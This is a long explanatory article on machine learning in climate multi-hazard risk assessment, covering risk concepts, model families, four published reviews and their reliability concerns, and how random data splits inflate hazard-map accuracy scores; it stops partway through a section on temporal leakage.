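# Machine learning for climate and multi-hazard risk assessment: what reviews report about reliability and data needs

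## What is climate multi-hazard risk assessment, and what does machine learning do in it?

Climate multi-hazard risk assessment estimates how much harm floods, landslides, wildfires, heatwaves, storms and droughts are likely to do in a given place, alone and in combination. Planners use the results to decide where to build and what to protect, and insurers use them to judge what they may have to pay. The older methods are physical simulation, statistics of past extremes and expert judgement. Machine learning adds models that use recorded examples, rather than equations written in advance, to learn how conditions relate to outcomes. *Harnessing data-driven methods for climate multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment* (Ferrario, Sanò and colleagues, 2026) reviews 153 papers from 2010 to 2024 and attributes the interest in these models to their ability to combine large, dissimilar datasets, from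 weather records and satellite images to newspaper reports, and to capture nonlinear relationships.

### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk

A hazard is a physical event or condition that can do harm, such as a flood or a heatwave. Exposure means the people, buildings, crops or other assets in the place a hazard can reach. Vulnerability is how badly they suffer when a hazard of a given strength strikes. Risk is the harm to be expected from all of these together, and its simplest formula is a product:

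risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

If a district has a 1% chance of a flood each year, and a flood would destroy 20% of the value of the 50 million dollars of property exposed to it, the expected loss is 0.01 × 50,000,000 × 0.2 = 100,000 dollars a year. This is a long-run average, since the district loses nothing in most years and 10 million dollars in a flood year. If a warmer climate raised the yearly chance to 2%, the expected loss would double even if the exposed property stayed the same. A full assessment repeats this calculation for floods of many sizes.

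The damage fraction usually comes from a damage curve. In *Recording disaster losses for improving risk modelling capacities*, Menoni, Bonadonna and colleagues (2017) describe how engineers plot repair cost against water depth for floods, with a separate curve for each type of building, depending on its material, its number of floors and whether it has a basement. These curves leave out the speed of the water and the sediment it carries, which can matter more than depth in a flash flood. They also transfer poorly between regions because they reflect the particular buildings that surveyors examined.

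The factors can affect one another, but multiplying them treats them as separate. For example, a town that spreads across a floodplain increases exposure, and the changes it makes to drainage can worsen the flood itself. Gill, Duncan and colleagues (2022), in *Handbook of Multi-hazard, Multi-Risk Definitions and Concepts*, therefore favour a more general view in which risk depends on hazard, exposure, vulnerability and time, each of which can alter the others.

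### Four levels of assessment

Anyone assessing the risk from more than one hazard has to decide whether the hazards affect one another. Ferrario and colleagues take their terms for this from a chapter by Zschau in the Disaster Risk Management Knowledge Centre's *Science for Disaster Risk Management 2017* (2017). The examples below all concern one imaginary village under a forested slope.

| Level | What the assessment takes into account | Example |
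|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer single hazard | Several hazards, each as if the others did not exist | A wildfire map laid over a map of debris flows (fast slides of mud and rock) |
| Multi-hazard | Several hazards and their effects on one another | An estimate of how much likelier debris flows become after a fire has burned the slope |
| Multi-hazard risk | Interacting hazards, with exposure and vulnerability, but no interaction between vulnerabilities | Expected yearly damage to the houses from fires and the debris flows that follow, on the assumption that a house is as sturdy after the fire as before |
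| Multi-risk | Interactions between hazards and also between vulnerabilities | The same estimate, with allowance for walls that the fire weakened and families who have nowhere else to go |

Not everyone uses these terms this way. The United Nations definition of "multi-hazard" covers both the selection of several major hazards and the cases where they interact. De Angeli notes in *Natural Hazards 101* that some authors reserve "multi-risk" for the study of economic, ecological and social risks side by side. Ward, Daniell and colleagues (2022) observe in *A research agenda towards disaster risk management pathways in multi-(hazard-)risk assessment* that researchers often use the terms interchangeably. Gill and colleagues, who adopt Zschau's definitions, concede that the labels are hard to tell apart. A paper's title is therefore a poor guide to its level, and Ferrario and colleagues had to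 reclassify the papers in their review as they read them.

### How a model learns from examples

Most models that predict hazards or their impacts use supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from examples that each pair a set of predictors with a known answer, called a label. For landslides, an example might be one small square of hillside. The predictors are its slope, rock type, yearly rainfall and distance from the nearest road, and the label is 1 if a landslide has occurred there and 0 if not. A label can also be a quantity, such as the next day's river flow. During training, the algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until the model's outputs are close to the labels. The trained model can then estimate the label for a place where only the predictors are known.

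A flexible model may match its training examples almost perfectly by fitting their random quirks, and then do badly on other data. This is called overfitting, and researchers guard against it by dividing their examples into three groups. They use training data to set the model's internal numbers, validation data to choose between models or settings, and test data, held back until the end, to calculate the score they publish. The test data must be separate from the validation data because the model chosen from many candidates did best on the validation data partly by chance. Hazard papers use these terms loosely, and many describe only two groups, so it is worth checking whether a paper had a true test set.

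Four families of model recur.

Random forests and boosted trees both combine many decision trees. A decision tree makes a prediction by following a series of yes-or-no questions about the predictors, such as whether the slope is steeper than 25 degrees or whether there is a river within 200 metres. A random forest grows hundreds of trees, each from a random resample of the examples and with a random choice of predictors at every branching, then averages their outputs or takes a majority vote. Boosting grows the trees in sequence, with each new tree reducing the errors left by the earlier ones.

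Convolutional neural networks work on grids such as maps and satellite images. They slide small filters across the grid, and training adjusts these filters to detect useful patterns, so a prediction for one point can use information from the area around it. Ferrario and colleagues describe a flood map in Tuscany for which the network used a five-by-five-pixel patch, 50 metres on a side, around each point, with nine predictors for every pixel.

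Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time. The most common kind in this field, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), carries an internal state from each step to the next, and trainable gates control how much of that state is kept. January snowfall can therefore affect the model's prediction of river flow in April.

A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, and treats the unknown quantity as a random function with that property. It returns a best estimate and a range around it that widens where data are sparse. Gaussian processes suit small data sets, but the computation they need increases steeply with the number of examples.

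The choice between these families depends largely on how much data is available. Ferrario and colleagues find that deep networks are mostly used to predict hazards, for which weather records are plentiful, while tree-based models are mostly used to predict harm, for which records are few and coarse. They cite a 2023 study in which Boudreault and colleagues compared nine methods of predicting weekly deaths in Montreal from weather and air pollution. Tree-based models usually did best overall, a generalised additive model, a statistical method, was more accurate on the peaks, and neural networks did worst, partly because the data set was small. That result applies to networks of that time, trained from scratch on one city's records.

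### From event inventory to finished map

The most common product of this work is the susceptibility map, which shows how prone each place is to a hazard, based on terrain, soil, land use and similar features. In *Evolution of Data-Driven Single- and Multi-Hazard Susceptibility Mapping*, Sreevalsan-Nair and Mundayatt (2025) found the procedures for floods and landslides similar enough to write as one algorithm. In a widely followed example, *A machine learning framework for multi-hazards modeling and mapping*, Yousefi, Pourghasemi and colleagues (2020) mapped snow avalanches, landslides, wildfires, land subsidence and floods in Chaharmahal and Bakhtiari, a mountainous province of 16,553 square kilometres in south-western Iran.

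They began with an event inventory, a list of where each hazard had occurred. Field surveys and government reports for 1977 to 2019 yielded 246 avalanches, 97 wildfires, 346 floods, 868 landslides and 1,902 cases of subsidence. (These add up to 3,459, four more than the total the paper gives.)

A model needs examples of places without events to compare with places where events happened, so Yousefi and colleagues next added an equal number of non-event places, chosen at random. According to Ferrario and colleagues, many other teams first exclude a buffer zone around each recorded event, to avoid labelling a spot just beside a landslide as safe. With either method, a label of 0 means only that nobody recorded an event there.

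Half of the sampled locations are places where avalanches or landslides have occurred, though these hazards have struck only a small part of the province. The model's output can therefore rank places by how prone they are, but it is not the yearly probability that the risk formula requires.

The team then prepared predictor layers with 10-by-10-metre pixels for terrain, geology, water and climate, vegetation and land use, and distance from roads and towns. It chose twelve layers for each hazard except avalanches, for which it chose eight. The climate and groundwater layers drew on data from 28 weather stations and 895 wells. The vegetation data came from satellite images taken in June 2018, near the end of the 42 years the inventory covers, so a model could easily pair an event from the 1980s with plant cover from 2018.

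The researchers used 70% of the points for training and held back 30% for what they call validation. They fitted three models to each hazard: a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates the two classes; a generalised linear model, which is a form of regression; and functional discriminant analysis, a more flexible method related to regression. None of the three belongs to the four families above. They scored the models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen hazard location above a randomly chosen non-hazard one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

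The support vector machine scored highest for floods (0.975), subsidence (0.943) and landslides (0.841), discriminant analysis for avalanches (0.912) and the linear model for wildfires (0.837). Some of these rankings mean little. The support vector machine scored 0.835 on wildfires, and a gap of 0.002 cannot show that either model is better when only about 29 of the 97 fires in the inventory were held back. The paper does not describe a third set of points for testing the top-scoring models again, and random splits of this kind are also weaker when neighbouring points are similar.

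Finally, the team ran the best model for each hazard over the whole province and sorted the pixels into four classes, from low to very high. They recoded the lower two classes as 0 and the upper two as 1, then added the five maps together. In the combined map, 16.5% of the province is free of all five hazards, and about half of the province is in the upper two classes for two or more hazards.

The map adds the hazards together without accounting for how they interact, so a pixel prone to both wildfire and landslides scores 2 whether or not a fire would loosen the slope. It uses roads and towns as predictors but doesn't count the people or buildings at each spot. The paper calls it a multi-hazard risk map, but adding the hazards this way makes it a multi-layer single-hazard map in Zschau's terms. Ferrario and colleagues place most of the susceptibility literature at the same level.

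Khan, Shafique and colleagues (2026) still follow this method in *An integrated multi-hazard assessment using machine learning*, citing the Iranian study as a model for their map of the Hunza district in northern Pakistan, but they replaced the final addition with a random forest of 500 trees. They took the forest's labels from the high and low classes of their separate hazard maps rather than from recorded events, so it could learn only to reproduce those maps in combination.

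### Four tasks, four standards of proof

A susceptibility map shows where a hazard is likely to occur. Researchers also use machine learning to forecast hazards days ahead, predict harm, and project risk decades ahead. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others.

The natural way to test a hazard map is to check whether the model identifies hazard locations it never saw in training, preferably in areas that were also excluded from training. Testing against events that happen after publication is stricter, and Sreevalsan-Nair and Mundayatt report a call for this kind of retrospective evaluation in landslide work. Susceptibility maps do not predict when a hazard will occur. *Wildfire Drivers, Impacts, and Predictive Modeling* explains that they rely on stable or slowly changing factors such as vegetation and terrain and are used to place firebreaks or plan patrols,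 whereas fire-weather forecasting estimates the short-term probability of fire.

A forecast has to get both the day and the place right. Forecasts can also be checked against the best evidence, because the outcome is known within days and researchers can repeat the test all year, comparing forecasts with measurements and with the physical models already in use. Deep learning has advanced furthest in forecasting. By 2022, researchers were using it for the whole process of medium-range weather forecasting, whereas earlier models had replaced only single steps.

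Models that predict harm use impact data, such as records of deaths, damage or crop loss, as their training labels instead of records of physical events. Dal Barco and colleagues (2024), in a study described by Ferrario and colleagues, used damage reports from coastal municipalities in the Veneto region of Italy. Their first model used each day's weather to estimate the probability that a municipality would report an impact, and a second used those daily probabilities to estimate the number of damaging events per year. A fair test needs years or places that were not in the training data. Even then, a wrong prediction is hard to interpret, because the weather forecast may have been wrong, the town may have built a sea wall, or an official may not have filed a report.

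Projection usually means training a model on past events and then feeding it the output of climate models. Park and Lee (2020) trained three algorithms on past coastal floods in South Korea, then used rainfall and tides from two scenarios of future greenhouse gas concentrations to estimate the risk for each decade from the 2030s to the 2080s. The past floods can test how well the algorithms fit the present coast, but there are no flood records for the 2080s. Such a projection therefore has to be judged on indirect evidence about whether the climate inputs are sound and whether the link between weather and flooding in the training years will still hold when the sea is higher and the coast has changed.

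## Which reviews have been done, and what do they find?

Four broad reviews cover machine learning for climate hazards and risk. Zennaro, Furlan and colleagues (2021) surveyed the first two decades of this work in *Exploring machine learning potential for climate change risk assessment*. Camps-Valls, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2025) reviewed extreme events in *Artificial intelligence for modeling and understanding extreme weather and climate events*, and Tiggeloven, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2025) reviewed early warning in *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems*. Ferrario and colleagues (2026) reviewed multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment.

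| Review | Subject | Sample | How the authors chose the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zennaro and colleagues | Machine learning in climate risk assessment | More than 1,200 articles, 2000 to 2020 | Publication statistics combined with a systematic review |
| Camps-Valls and colleagues | Detection, prediction and explanation of extreme events | No counted sample | Examples for each task, and case studies of droughts, heatwaves, wildfires and floods |
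| Tiggeloven and colleagues | Artificial intelligence in early warning systems | 324 papers, 2010 to 2025 | A search of Scopus, a large bibliographic database, found 1,344 papers; two researchers screened titles, abstracts and keywords |
| Ferrario and colleagues | Data-driven methods for several hazards and their risks | 153 papers, 2010 to 2024 | Four separate Scopus searches, then screening by title, abstract and full text |

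The figure of 1,200 articles comes from *Artificial intelligence, the new frontier in climate change risks assessment*, an account by the Euro-Mediterranean Center on Climate Change (CMCC), where some of the reviewers work. Camps-Valls and colleagues wrote a narrative review, which can explain how a problem arises but can't show how common it is. Tiggeloven and colleagues provide most of the counts needed to show that.

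Several reviews are narrower. Sreevalsan-Nair and Mundayatt cover susceptibility maps, mainly for floods and landslides, and *Wildfire Drivers, Impacts, and Predictive Modeling* covers fire. *Environmental predictors and machine learning models for climate-health risk prediction* (2026) is a global systematic review of models that predict health risks from extreme weather.

Reviewers also rely on *Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence* (Reichstein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), which is a perspective article rather than a systematic review. Ferrario and colleagues cite it for the claim that models trained on past conditions will become unsuitable as hazards, exposure and vulnerability change. The argument is strong, but it is not based on a count of models that have failed in this way.

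### Which methods serve which task

The choice of method depends on the form of the data as well as the amount. Ferrario and colleagues report that convolutional networks dominate work with satellite images. A typical use is comparing images taken before and after an event to map flooded land, landslide scars or damaged buildings. This comparison requires a clear view at the right time, but storms tend to bring clouds, and a satellite may not pass overhead until the water has gone down.

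Recurrent networks such as the LSTM suit hazards that build up over time, and researchers use them for river flow, soil moisture and storm surges. Researchers usually use random forests and boosted trees both to predict harm and to project it into the future. To estimate the chance that two extremes coincide, such as a swollen river and a high sea, many researchers use copulas instead of machine learning. A copula is a statistical function that joins the separate probability distributions of two or more quantities into a joint one.

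Tree-based methods appear in 32% of the early-warning papers that Tiggeloven and colleagues reviewed, convolutional networks in 26%, recurrent networks in 22%, and feedforward networks, in which information passes once from input to output, also in 22%. The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper can use several methods. They measure how often each method is used, not how well it predicts.

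The methods also vary by hazard. Studies of earthquakes mostly use neural networks, while studies of drought almost exclusively use older methods such as decision trees. Tiggeloven and colleagues suggest that seismic signals contain complex patterns that neural networks are good at extracting, whereas analysts often define droughts by thresholds, which suit decision trees. The amount of data is probably also part of the reason, since seismometers record continuously but a region may have only a handful of severe droughts on record.

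Health studies show that a model can perform poorly when it is too complex for its data. Most of these studies predict excess deaths, and they have to separate a slow trend with many causes from short peaks during heatwaves, when deaths may follow the heat by several days. Ferrario and colleagues describe a Canadian study by Côté and colleagues (2024), who predicted daily deaths from three days of temperatures together with age, income and time of year. A Gaussian process predicted daily deaths best, especially in extreme temperatures. A package that selects and tunes models automatically did slightly better on yearly deaths by area. A deep Gaussian process, which stacks several Gaussian processes and is harder to tune, did worst. Neural networks also did worst on weekly deaths in the Montreal comparison, but two studies from one country are weak evidence for a general rule.

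Busker and colleagues (2024) used boosted trees to predict food crises in the Horn of Africa up to twelve months ahead, using climate data as well as data on food and fuel prices, conflict and humanitarian aid. Their model did better in areas that combine herding with farming than in areas that mainly grow crops. A single overall score would not show this difference, which matters to an aid agency.

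### Which hazards researchers study

Zennaro and colleagues found that floods and landslides were the most studied events up to 2020. They are also the most studied climate hazards in the early-warning sample, where floods account for 28% of papers and landslides for 17%. Earthquakes account for 21%, so a good part of that sample is not about climate risk.

Zennaro, quoted by CMCC, explains the focus on floods and landslides by saying they are probably the most relevant and frequent events worldwide. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a supervised susceptibility model needs a catalogue of past events with clear outlines on the ground. Landslides and fires leave scars that can be mapped, but heatwaves, hailstorms and gales leave no clear outline, and researchers have left these hazards out of susceptibility mapping. The two explanations could both be true. If the need for mapped events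 explains much of the focus, the amount of research on a hazard is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

### From research to working warnings

The United Nations initiative Early Warnings for All, which aims to protect everyone on Earth with warning systems by 2027, divides such a system into four pillars: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond. Tiggeloven and colleagues assigned 55% of the 324 papers in their sample to risk knowledge, 38% to forecasting, 6% to communication and 1%, or about three papers, to response.

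The split between the two large groups is not clear-cut. The reviewers placed a paper under forecasting if it described a practical implementation of monitoring or detection, and under risk knowledge if it added to knowledge about warning. A study that predicts floods but builds no system could therefore count as risk knowledge, even if it does not cover the people in the flood's path. Few of the papers deal explicitly with exposure and vulnerability. Tiggeloven and colleagues conclude that monitoring and forecasting is the main area of application, although the risk knowledge group is larger.

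The small share for communication and response is harder to dismiss, but it also depends on the search. Every search required the words "early warning", and the reviewers acknowledge that this missed studies of humanitarian preparedness that use other terms.

This neglect matters because people have died despite accurate forecasts. Camps-Valls and colleagues note that forecasters predicted Storm Daniel's landfall in Libya four days ahead, but poor communication contributed to the deaths that followed. They also blame ineffective warnings for the toll of the floods in Germany in 2021 and Spain in 2024. False alarms are also a danger, because people who have heard too many may ignore the next warning. Improving a model's forecast score does little to solve either problem without work on warning thresholds, messages and trust.

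Tiggeloven and colleagues report that several operational systems already use large language models to help translate warnings into other languages. Little has been done so far to tailor warnings to a person's age or disability.

The same review contains the most direct evidence on how much of this research reaches practice. Of the studies tied to a specific location, about 79% were research only, and about 21% were prototypes or systems in use. Three details affect how to read this:

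- The split covers 158 papers, not all 324, because the reviewers classified only papers that named a place.
- The 21%, or about 33 papers, includes prototypes that no warning service had adopted. The share in actual operation must be lower, unless every one of those papers describes a working system, and the review gives no separate figure.
- The reviewers excluded reports from outside academic publishing, and weather services and companies may describe their systems only in such reports. This could make deployment look rarer than it is.

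The figure suggests that most published work stops at a case study, but it doesn't measure what fraction of the world's warning systems use machine learning.

The literature is also not yet mature, as more than 40% of the 324 papers appeared in 2024. Tiggeloven and colleagues note that the rapid growth coincides with the launch of the United Nations initiative in 2022, but interest in artificial intelligence rose sharply in almost every field in those years, so the initiative may have contributed little.

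### What changed between 2021 and 2026

Zennaro and colleagues found that few studies assessed risk under future climate scenarios, and that researchers had not yet applied machine learning to cascading and compound hazards. According to CMCC, so few studies looked at future scenarios likely because many data series were too short to train a model for projections as far ahead as 2100.

Studies of the future have become more varied since then. Ferrario and colleagues include 22 papers on future hazards and impacts, some of which consider changes beyond climate. Hoch and colleagues (2021) predicted water-related conflict in Africa up to 2050 from climate projections together with population, education, income and governance. Ya and colleagues (2023) combined climate scenarios with projected changes in land use on the Tibetan Plateau. In South Korea, Park and colleagues (2023) compared sea walls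 with green spaces of equal construction cost as protection against coastal floods.

Most of these studies train a model on past data and apply it to projected conditions, a weakness Zennaro's review already implied. Having more such studies does not make the method sounder. Some also cover only a few future years. Lim and Kim (2022), for example, projected landslides from yearly values for 2050 and 2092. Ferrario and colleagues see some value in this because averages over many years can hide a particular extreme, but they warn that the chosen years may not represent the range of possible futures.

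Research has made little progress on interacting hazards. Only four of the 324 papers in Tiggeloven's review deal with several hazards, and just one of those models an interaction, between river and coastal flooding. Ferrario and colleagues find studies of compound events, but many of these rely on copulas and other statistical methods.

Satellites and text mining of newspapers now provide records that hardly existed in usable form before, but the 2026 review still treats the shortage of good impact data as a major bottleneck.

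The methods have changed quickly. Zennaro and colleagues most often found decision trees, random forests and artificial neural networks. By 2025, reviewers were describing transformers, which learn how parts of a long sequence or large map relate to each other, and general models of the atmosphere and ocean. Tiggeloven's review gives the example of Aurora, which was trained on more than a million hours of geophysical data. It outperformed traditional numerical systems in several kinds of forecast while using a small fraction of the computing power. Such models help most with forecasting, and they do not fill the gaps in damage records.

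The comparison is limited because Ferrario and colleagues ran a separate search for studies of the future. They were bound to find some, so the 22 papers cannot show that the share of such work has risen. Their sample also ends in 2024, so the comparison is closer to one of 2020 with 2024 than of 2021 with 2026, and its findings about particular models are already out of date.

### The reliability problems they name

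The reviews largely agree on what makes predictions unreliable, though they come at it from different sides.

| Problem | How it arises | Reviews that name it |
|---|---|---|
| A changing climate | The link between weather and harm in past records may not hold in future | Camps-Valls and colleagues; Ferrario and colleagues |
| Short records and few extremes | Severe events are rare, so models learn mostly from ordinary conditions | CMCC, on Zennaro's review; Camps-Valls and colleagues; Tiggeloven and colleagues; Ferrario and colleagues |
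| Tests too close to the training data | A random split puts similar neighbouring places on both sides, which raises the score | Ferrario and colleagues |
| Uneven coverage | Models trained where data are plentiful may do badly elsewhere | Camps-Valls and colleagues; Tiggeloven and colleagues; Ferrario and colleagues |
| Cleaner data in training than in use | Live forecasts, sensors and images contain errors and gaps | Camps-Valls and colleagues; Tiggeloven and colleagues |
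| Hazards treated one at a time | The model leaves out how one hazard changes the next | Zennaro and colleagues; Tiggeloven and colleagues; Ferrario and colleagues |
| Fixed exposure and vulnerability | Maps of people and buildings stay the same while towns grow and defences change | Tiggeloven and colleagues; Ferrario and colleagues |
| Missing or partial uncertainty | A single number hides noise in the data and doubt about the model | Camps-Valls and colleagues; Tiggeloven and colleagues; Ferrario and colleagues |
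| Opaque models and weak explanations | Users cannot check why a model gave a warning, and different explanation methods can disagree | Camps-Valls and colleagues; Tiggeloven and colleagues; Ferrario and colleagues |

Differences between training data and operational data are easy to overlook. Camps-Valls and colleagues explain that developers typically train models on reanalysis and cloud-free satellite images. In operation, the model receives cloudy images and weather forecasts that contain errors, so its published score may reflect conditions that are rare in practice. Tiggeloven and colleagues, citing a review of flash-flood prediction by Al-Rawas and colleagues, warn that badly calibrated sensors or an unreliable network can cause false alarms and missed events, however good the model is.

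Camps-Valls and colleagues warn that routine data cleaning can discard the extreme events a model is meant to learn. Analysts remove outliers because they are often instrument errors, but some are real extremes.

Camps-Valls et al. and Ferrario et al. both favour hybrid models, which combine machine learning with physical equations or constraints, as a partial remedy. The rule that water is conserved, for example, still applies in a storm larger than any in the training data. Ferrario et al. add that hybrid models need expert knowledge of the physics, can take a lot of computing, and often require their builders to tune the balance between physics and machine learning case by case.

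The number of reviews that mention a problem does not measure how serious it is, and few entries in the table are based on a count. Ferrario and colleagues state that random splits routinely inflate scores and that few studies test on separate areas, but they give no number for either. Their tables list each paper's application, data, location and method. Readers can find the size of the inflation only in experiments that tested the same model both on random splits and on separate areas.

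### How good is the evidence from the reviews?

Ferrario and colleagues searched only Scopus, only in English, and kept papers that Scopus classes under environmental or earth science. This would have excluded studies classed only under medicine or computer science. Tiggeloven and colleagues also relied on Scopus and English, and included only open-access papers. Both samples probably under-represent research from regions that publish in other languages or in local journals.

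The 2026 review's final selection is a bigger reason not to treat its shares as representative of the field. After screening studies for relevance and model validation, the authors chose papers partly for variety in data, geography, hazard and method. The screening counts in their reply to the referees show the effect of this choice (the paper was then called *Harnessing Machine Learning methods for climate multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment*).

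| Research question | Records found | Left after abstract screening | Final sample | Share kept in the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 24,335 | 376 | 52 | 14% |
| Hazards | 9,542 | 107 | 50 | 47% |
| Risk | 22,054 | 214 | 29 | 14% |
| Future | 1,961 | 67 | 22 | 33% |

The last step kept almost half of the hazard papers but only one in seven of the risk papers, so a tally across all 153 papers gives methods common in hazard prediction more weight than they had among the papers that passed the abstract stage. Studies of the future make up 14% of the final sample, compared with 3% of the records from the four searches. Neither figure is the true share for the field, because the searches used different keywords and could return the same paper more than once.

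Selecting studies for variety was sensible for a review meant to show what researchers have tried, because it prevents a few popular methods or regions from crowding out everything else. However, a review that selects studies this way can't also provide a complete count of the research.

The authors also did not give each study a numerical quality score. They judged quality while reading, partly by whether a paper used cross-validation, an independent test set or a comparison with other models. This is common in reviews of this kind, but it leaves no way to compare the findings of well-tested studies with those of weak ones. When the review reports that a random forest outperformed a support vector machine, for example, that result is only as reliable as the test in the original paper.

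Two anonymous referees reviewed an earlier draft of *Harnessing Machine Learning methods for climate multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment* (2025), and the journal published their comments with the preprint. The first objected that the draft compiled papers without a critical synthesis and did not report its search terms or how it assessed quality. The second found no discussion of uncertainty or hybrid models. Ferrario, replying for the authors, disputed that the work lacked novelty but accepted most of the other criticisms.

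The published version is much better as a result. It describes its search and screening, discusses uncertainty and hybrid models at length, and includes a section on limitations. The first referee's complaint still partly applies, because much of the text goes through the studies one by one and reports each one's findings in that study's own terms.

The reviews are not independent. Silvia Torresan is an author of the reviews led by Zennaro, Tiggeloven and Ferrario, and Andrea Critto is an author of Zennaro's and Ferrario's. Markus Reichstein, who led the 2025 perspective, is also an author of the reviews by Camps-Valls and by Tiggeloven. The samples overlap too. Busker's study of food crises, for example, appears in both Tiggeloven's review and Ferrario's. Shared authors are normal in a specialised field and don't make the conclusions wrong, but agreement among four of these reviews is weaker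 evidence of a problem than four independent confirmations would be. The experiments that measured the problem directly are better evidence.

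## Why do published accuracy scores often overstate how well hazard maps predict?

Most hazard maps are scored with an AUC calculated on a random 20% or 30% of the event and non-event places, as in the general procedure that Sreevalsan-Nair and Mundayatt describe. In *Assessing and mapping multi-hazard risk susceptibility using a machine learning technique*, Pourghasemi, Kariminejad and colleagues (2020) mapped floods, landslides and forest fires in Iran's Fars Province this way and reported AUCs of 0.834, 0.939 and 0.943.

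Published accuracy scores can be too high because the test places lie next to the training places, or because the places without events are too easy to recognise. Readers can also misjudge a good score if half the test places are hazardous but very few places in the landscape are.

### How a random split repeats the training data

Spatial autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. Two points 100 metres apart on a hillside usually have the same rock, rainfall and forest, and one storm may cause landslides at both.

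Suppose an inventory contains six landslides on one slope, and a team randomly sets aside 30% of the inventory's points for testing. If one of the six is in the test set, the chance that the other five are too is about 0.3⁵, or 1 in 400. The model has therefore almost always trained on at least one landslide from the same slope.

When test sites are chosen at random, most have a close neighbour in the training data, so a flexible model can classify them correctly without learning why slopes fail. If the predictors include elevation, rainfall and distance from the nearest road, a few yes-or-no questions are enough to single out a hillside with a landslide in the training data, and the model can label everything on it as prone to landslides. It will then get a test landslide on the same hillside right. In the next valley, the same elevation and distance from a road may not indicate landslide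 risk, but a random test can't reveal this because it rarely includes places far from the training data.

When information about the test answers reaches the model during training, researchers call it data leakage. *Custom Loss Functions in Fuel Moisture Modeling* (2025) points out that simple random sampling can cause leakage in time as well as space, because the model trains on observations made later than those it has to predict.

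Cross-validation alone doesn't solve the problem. Researchers divide the examples into groups called folds, train the model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested it on every fold. If they assign points to folds at random, neighbouring points still end up in both the training and test data.

Spatial block cross-validation assigns whole areas to folds instead. When the area containing the six landslides is used for testing, none of them is in the training data, so the model has to predict from what it learned in other areas. *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids* (2026) uses this method for flash floods in Himachal Pradesh, India, with 460 small watersheds grouped into five compact blocks.

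When training and test blocks share a border, some test points are still close to training points. *DailyWildfireCAN* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the next day's wildfire spread in Canada, deals with this by dropping all fires within 50 kilometres of the held-out regions from the training and validation data.

Block size is a compromise. *Influence of river incision on landslides triggered in Nepal* (2025) lists the requirements for its grid of squares. The squares must be small enough to separate ground with landslides from ground without, but the training squares must also cover every category of each predictor, because a model can't estimate the effect of a rock type missing from its training data. The training and test squares also need comparable numbers of landslides.

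### The same model scored both ways

The most controlled measurement comes from a crop study, *Cross-Validation Strategy Impacts the Performance and Interpretation of Machine Learning Models* (Sweet, Müller and colleagues, 2023). The team trained a random forest to predict maize yields from 37 climate variables. A crop simulation generated the yields from 1948 to 2008 weather, so the same rules linked weather to yield in every place and year. The team set aside the last six years and two regions on different continents.

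The accuracy measure is R², the share of the variation in yields that the model's predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse than that. The model scored 0.82 in random cross-validation. The same type of model, retrained on all the training data, scored 0.57 in the held-out regions, 0.43 in the held-out years, and 0.40 where both the region and the years were new. With yields from a second crop simulation, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.25.

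Changes in farming can't explain these drops, because the simulated rules never changed. Real crops respond differently from region to region, so a model trained on real harvests could lose even more accuracy. Sweet and colleagues expect the effect in observed data too, but its size will depend on the data. *Generalization and Feature Attribution in Machine Learning Models for Crop Yield* (2025) describes the lack of independent tests across time and under extreme conditions as a persistent problem in yield studies.

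The forest seems to have made its predictions partly by identifying places and years. Random cross-validation ranked sunlight in the third month before sowing as the fifth most important of the 37 variables, although weather that early has little direct effect on the simulated crop. When the test used folds with different climates, this variable fell to the bottom third. Removing all three variables for that month slightly lowered the cross-validation score but slightly raised the score on new years and regions.

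Studies of real landslides usually find smaller drops in accuracy scores. *Random Cross-Validation Produces Biased Assessment of Machine Learning Performance* (2025) compared seven algorithms on 1,460 landslides in the Arequipa region of Peru. Scores from random cross-validation were often 6% to 18% higher than those from spatial cross-validation. The gap was generally wider for complex models such as random forests than for simple ones such as logistic regression.

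The Peruvian models also appeared to improve considerably under random testing as the team added predictors. They showed no such gain under spatial testing, as one would expect if the extra predictors mainly helped the models recognise places like those in the training data. Another of the seven algorithms, k-nearest neighbours, classifies a place using the most similar training examples. It scored best with 27 examples under random testing and 241 under spatial testing, so random testing led to a much more local rule.

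Subtracting a standard 6% or 18% from a published score won't correct it, because the gap between random and spatial scores varies with the size of the folds. When the Peruvian team used fewer and larger folds, which put the test areas farther from the training areas, the spatial scores fell further and the random scores hardly changed.

In *Increasing landslide susceptibility and intensity under climate change for Aotearoa New Zealand*, Dreyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) modelled the landslides from Cyclone Gabrielle. The models' AUC was about 0.9 with random folds and 0.84 to 0.85 with spatial folds. Even the lower scores mean that the models rank slopes well. However, all the landslides came from that one storm in 2023, so neither test measures how well the models would predict landslides in another storm.

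A weaker model stops being useful after a smaller drop in accuracy. In *Effect of Construction Restrictions on Future Landslide Exposure Under Land-Use Simulation*, a logistic regression for a county in southwest China had an AUC of 0.708, which fell to between 0.652 and 0.680 when the researchers held out whole blocks for testing.

Some models score almost as well in spatial tests, where whole parts of the study area are held out, as they do on a random split. *Synergising Local Geo-Environmental Characteristics with Spatial Context for Enhancing Landslide Susceptibility Mapping* (2026) found its spatial results broadly consistent with its random split, with a mean AUC of 0.951 for the best model. One of the five folds was the original experimental one, which makes agreement somewhat more likely. The two scores can also be close if the same kinds of slope recur across the study area, because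 each held-out part then resembles parts the model has seen.

Rüther, Haualand and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial machine learning modelling reveals that soil indicators and tree type*, trace the call for spatial cross-validation in landslide research back to a 2005 paper by Brenning. Yet they say that most recent studies of shallow landslides appear to use random cross-validation or none, and they suspect that overfitting explains the almost perfect scores many report. They support this with examples rather than a count of studies.

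### Leakage through shared days and shared events

Records from different places can also come from the same day. *RainCheck* (2026) predicted rainfall at weather stations in Bangladesh, and some of its models received only calendar information. Such a model can learn that July is wet, but it shouldn't be able to distinguish a rainy 12 July from a dry one.

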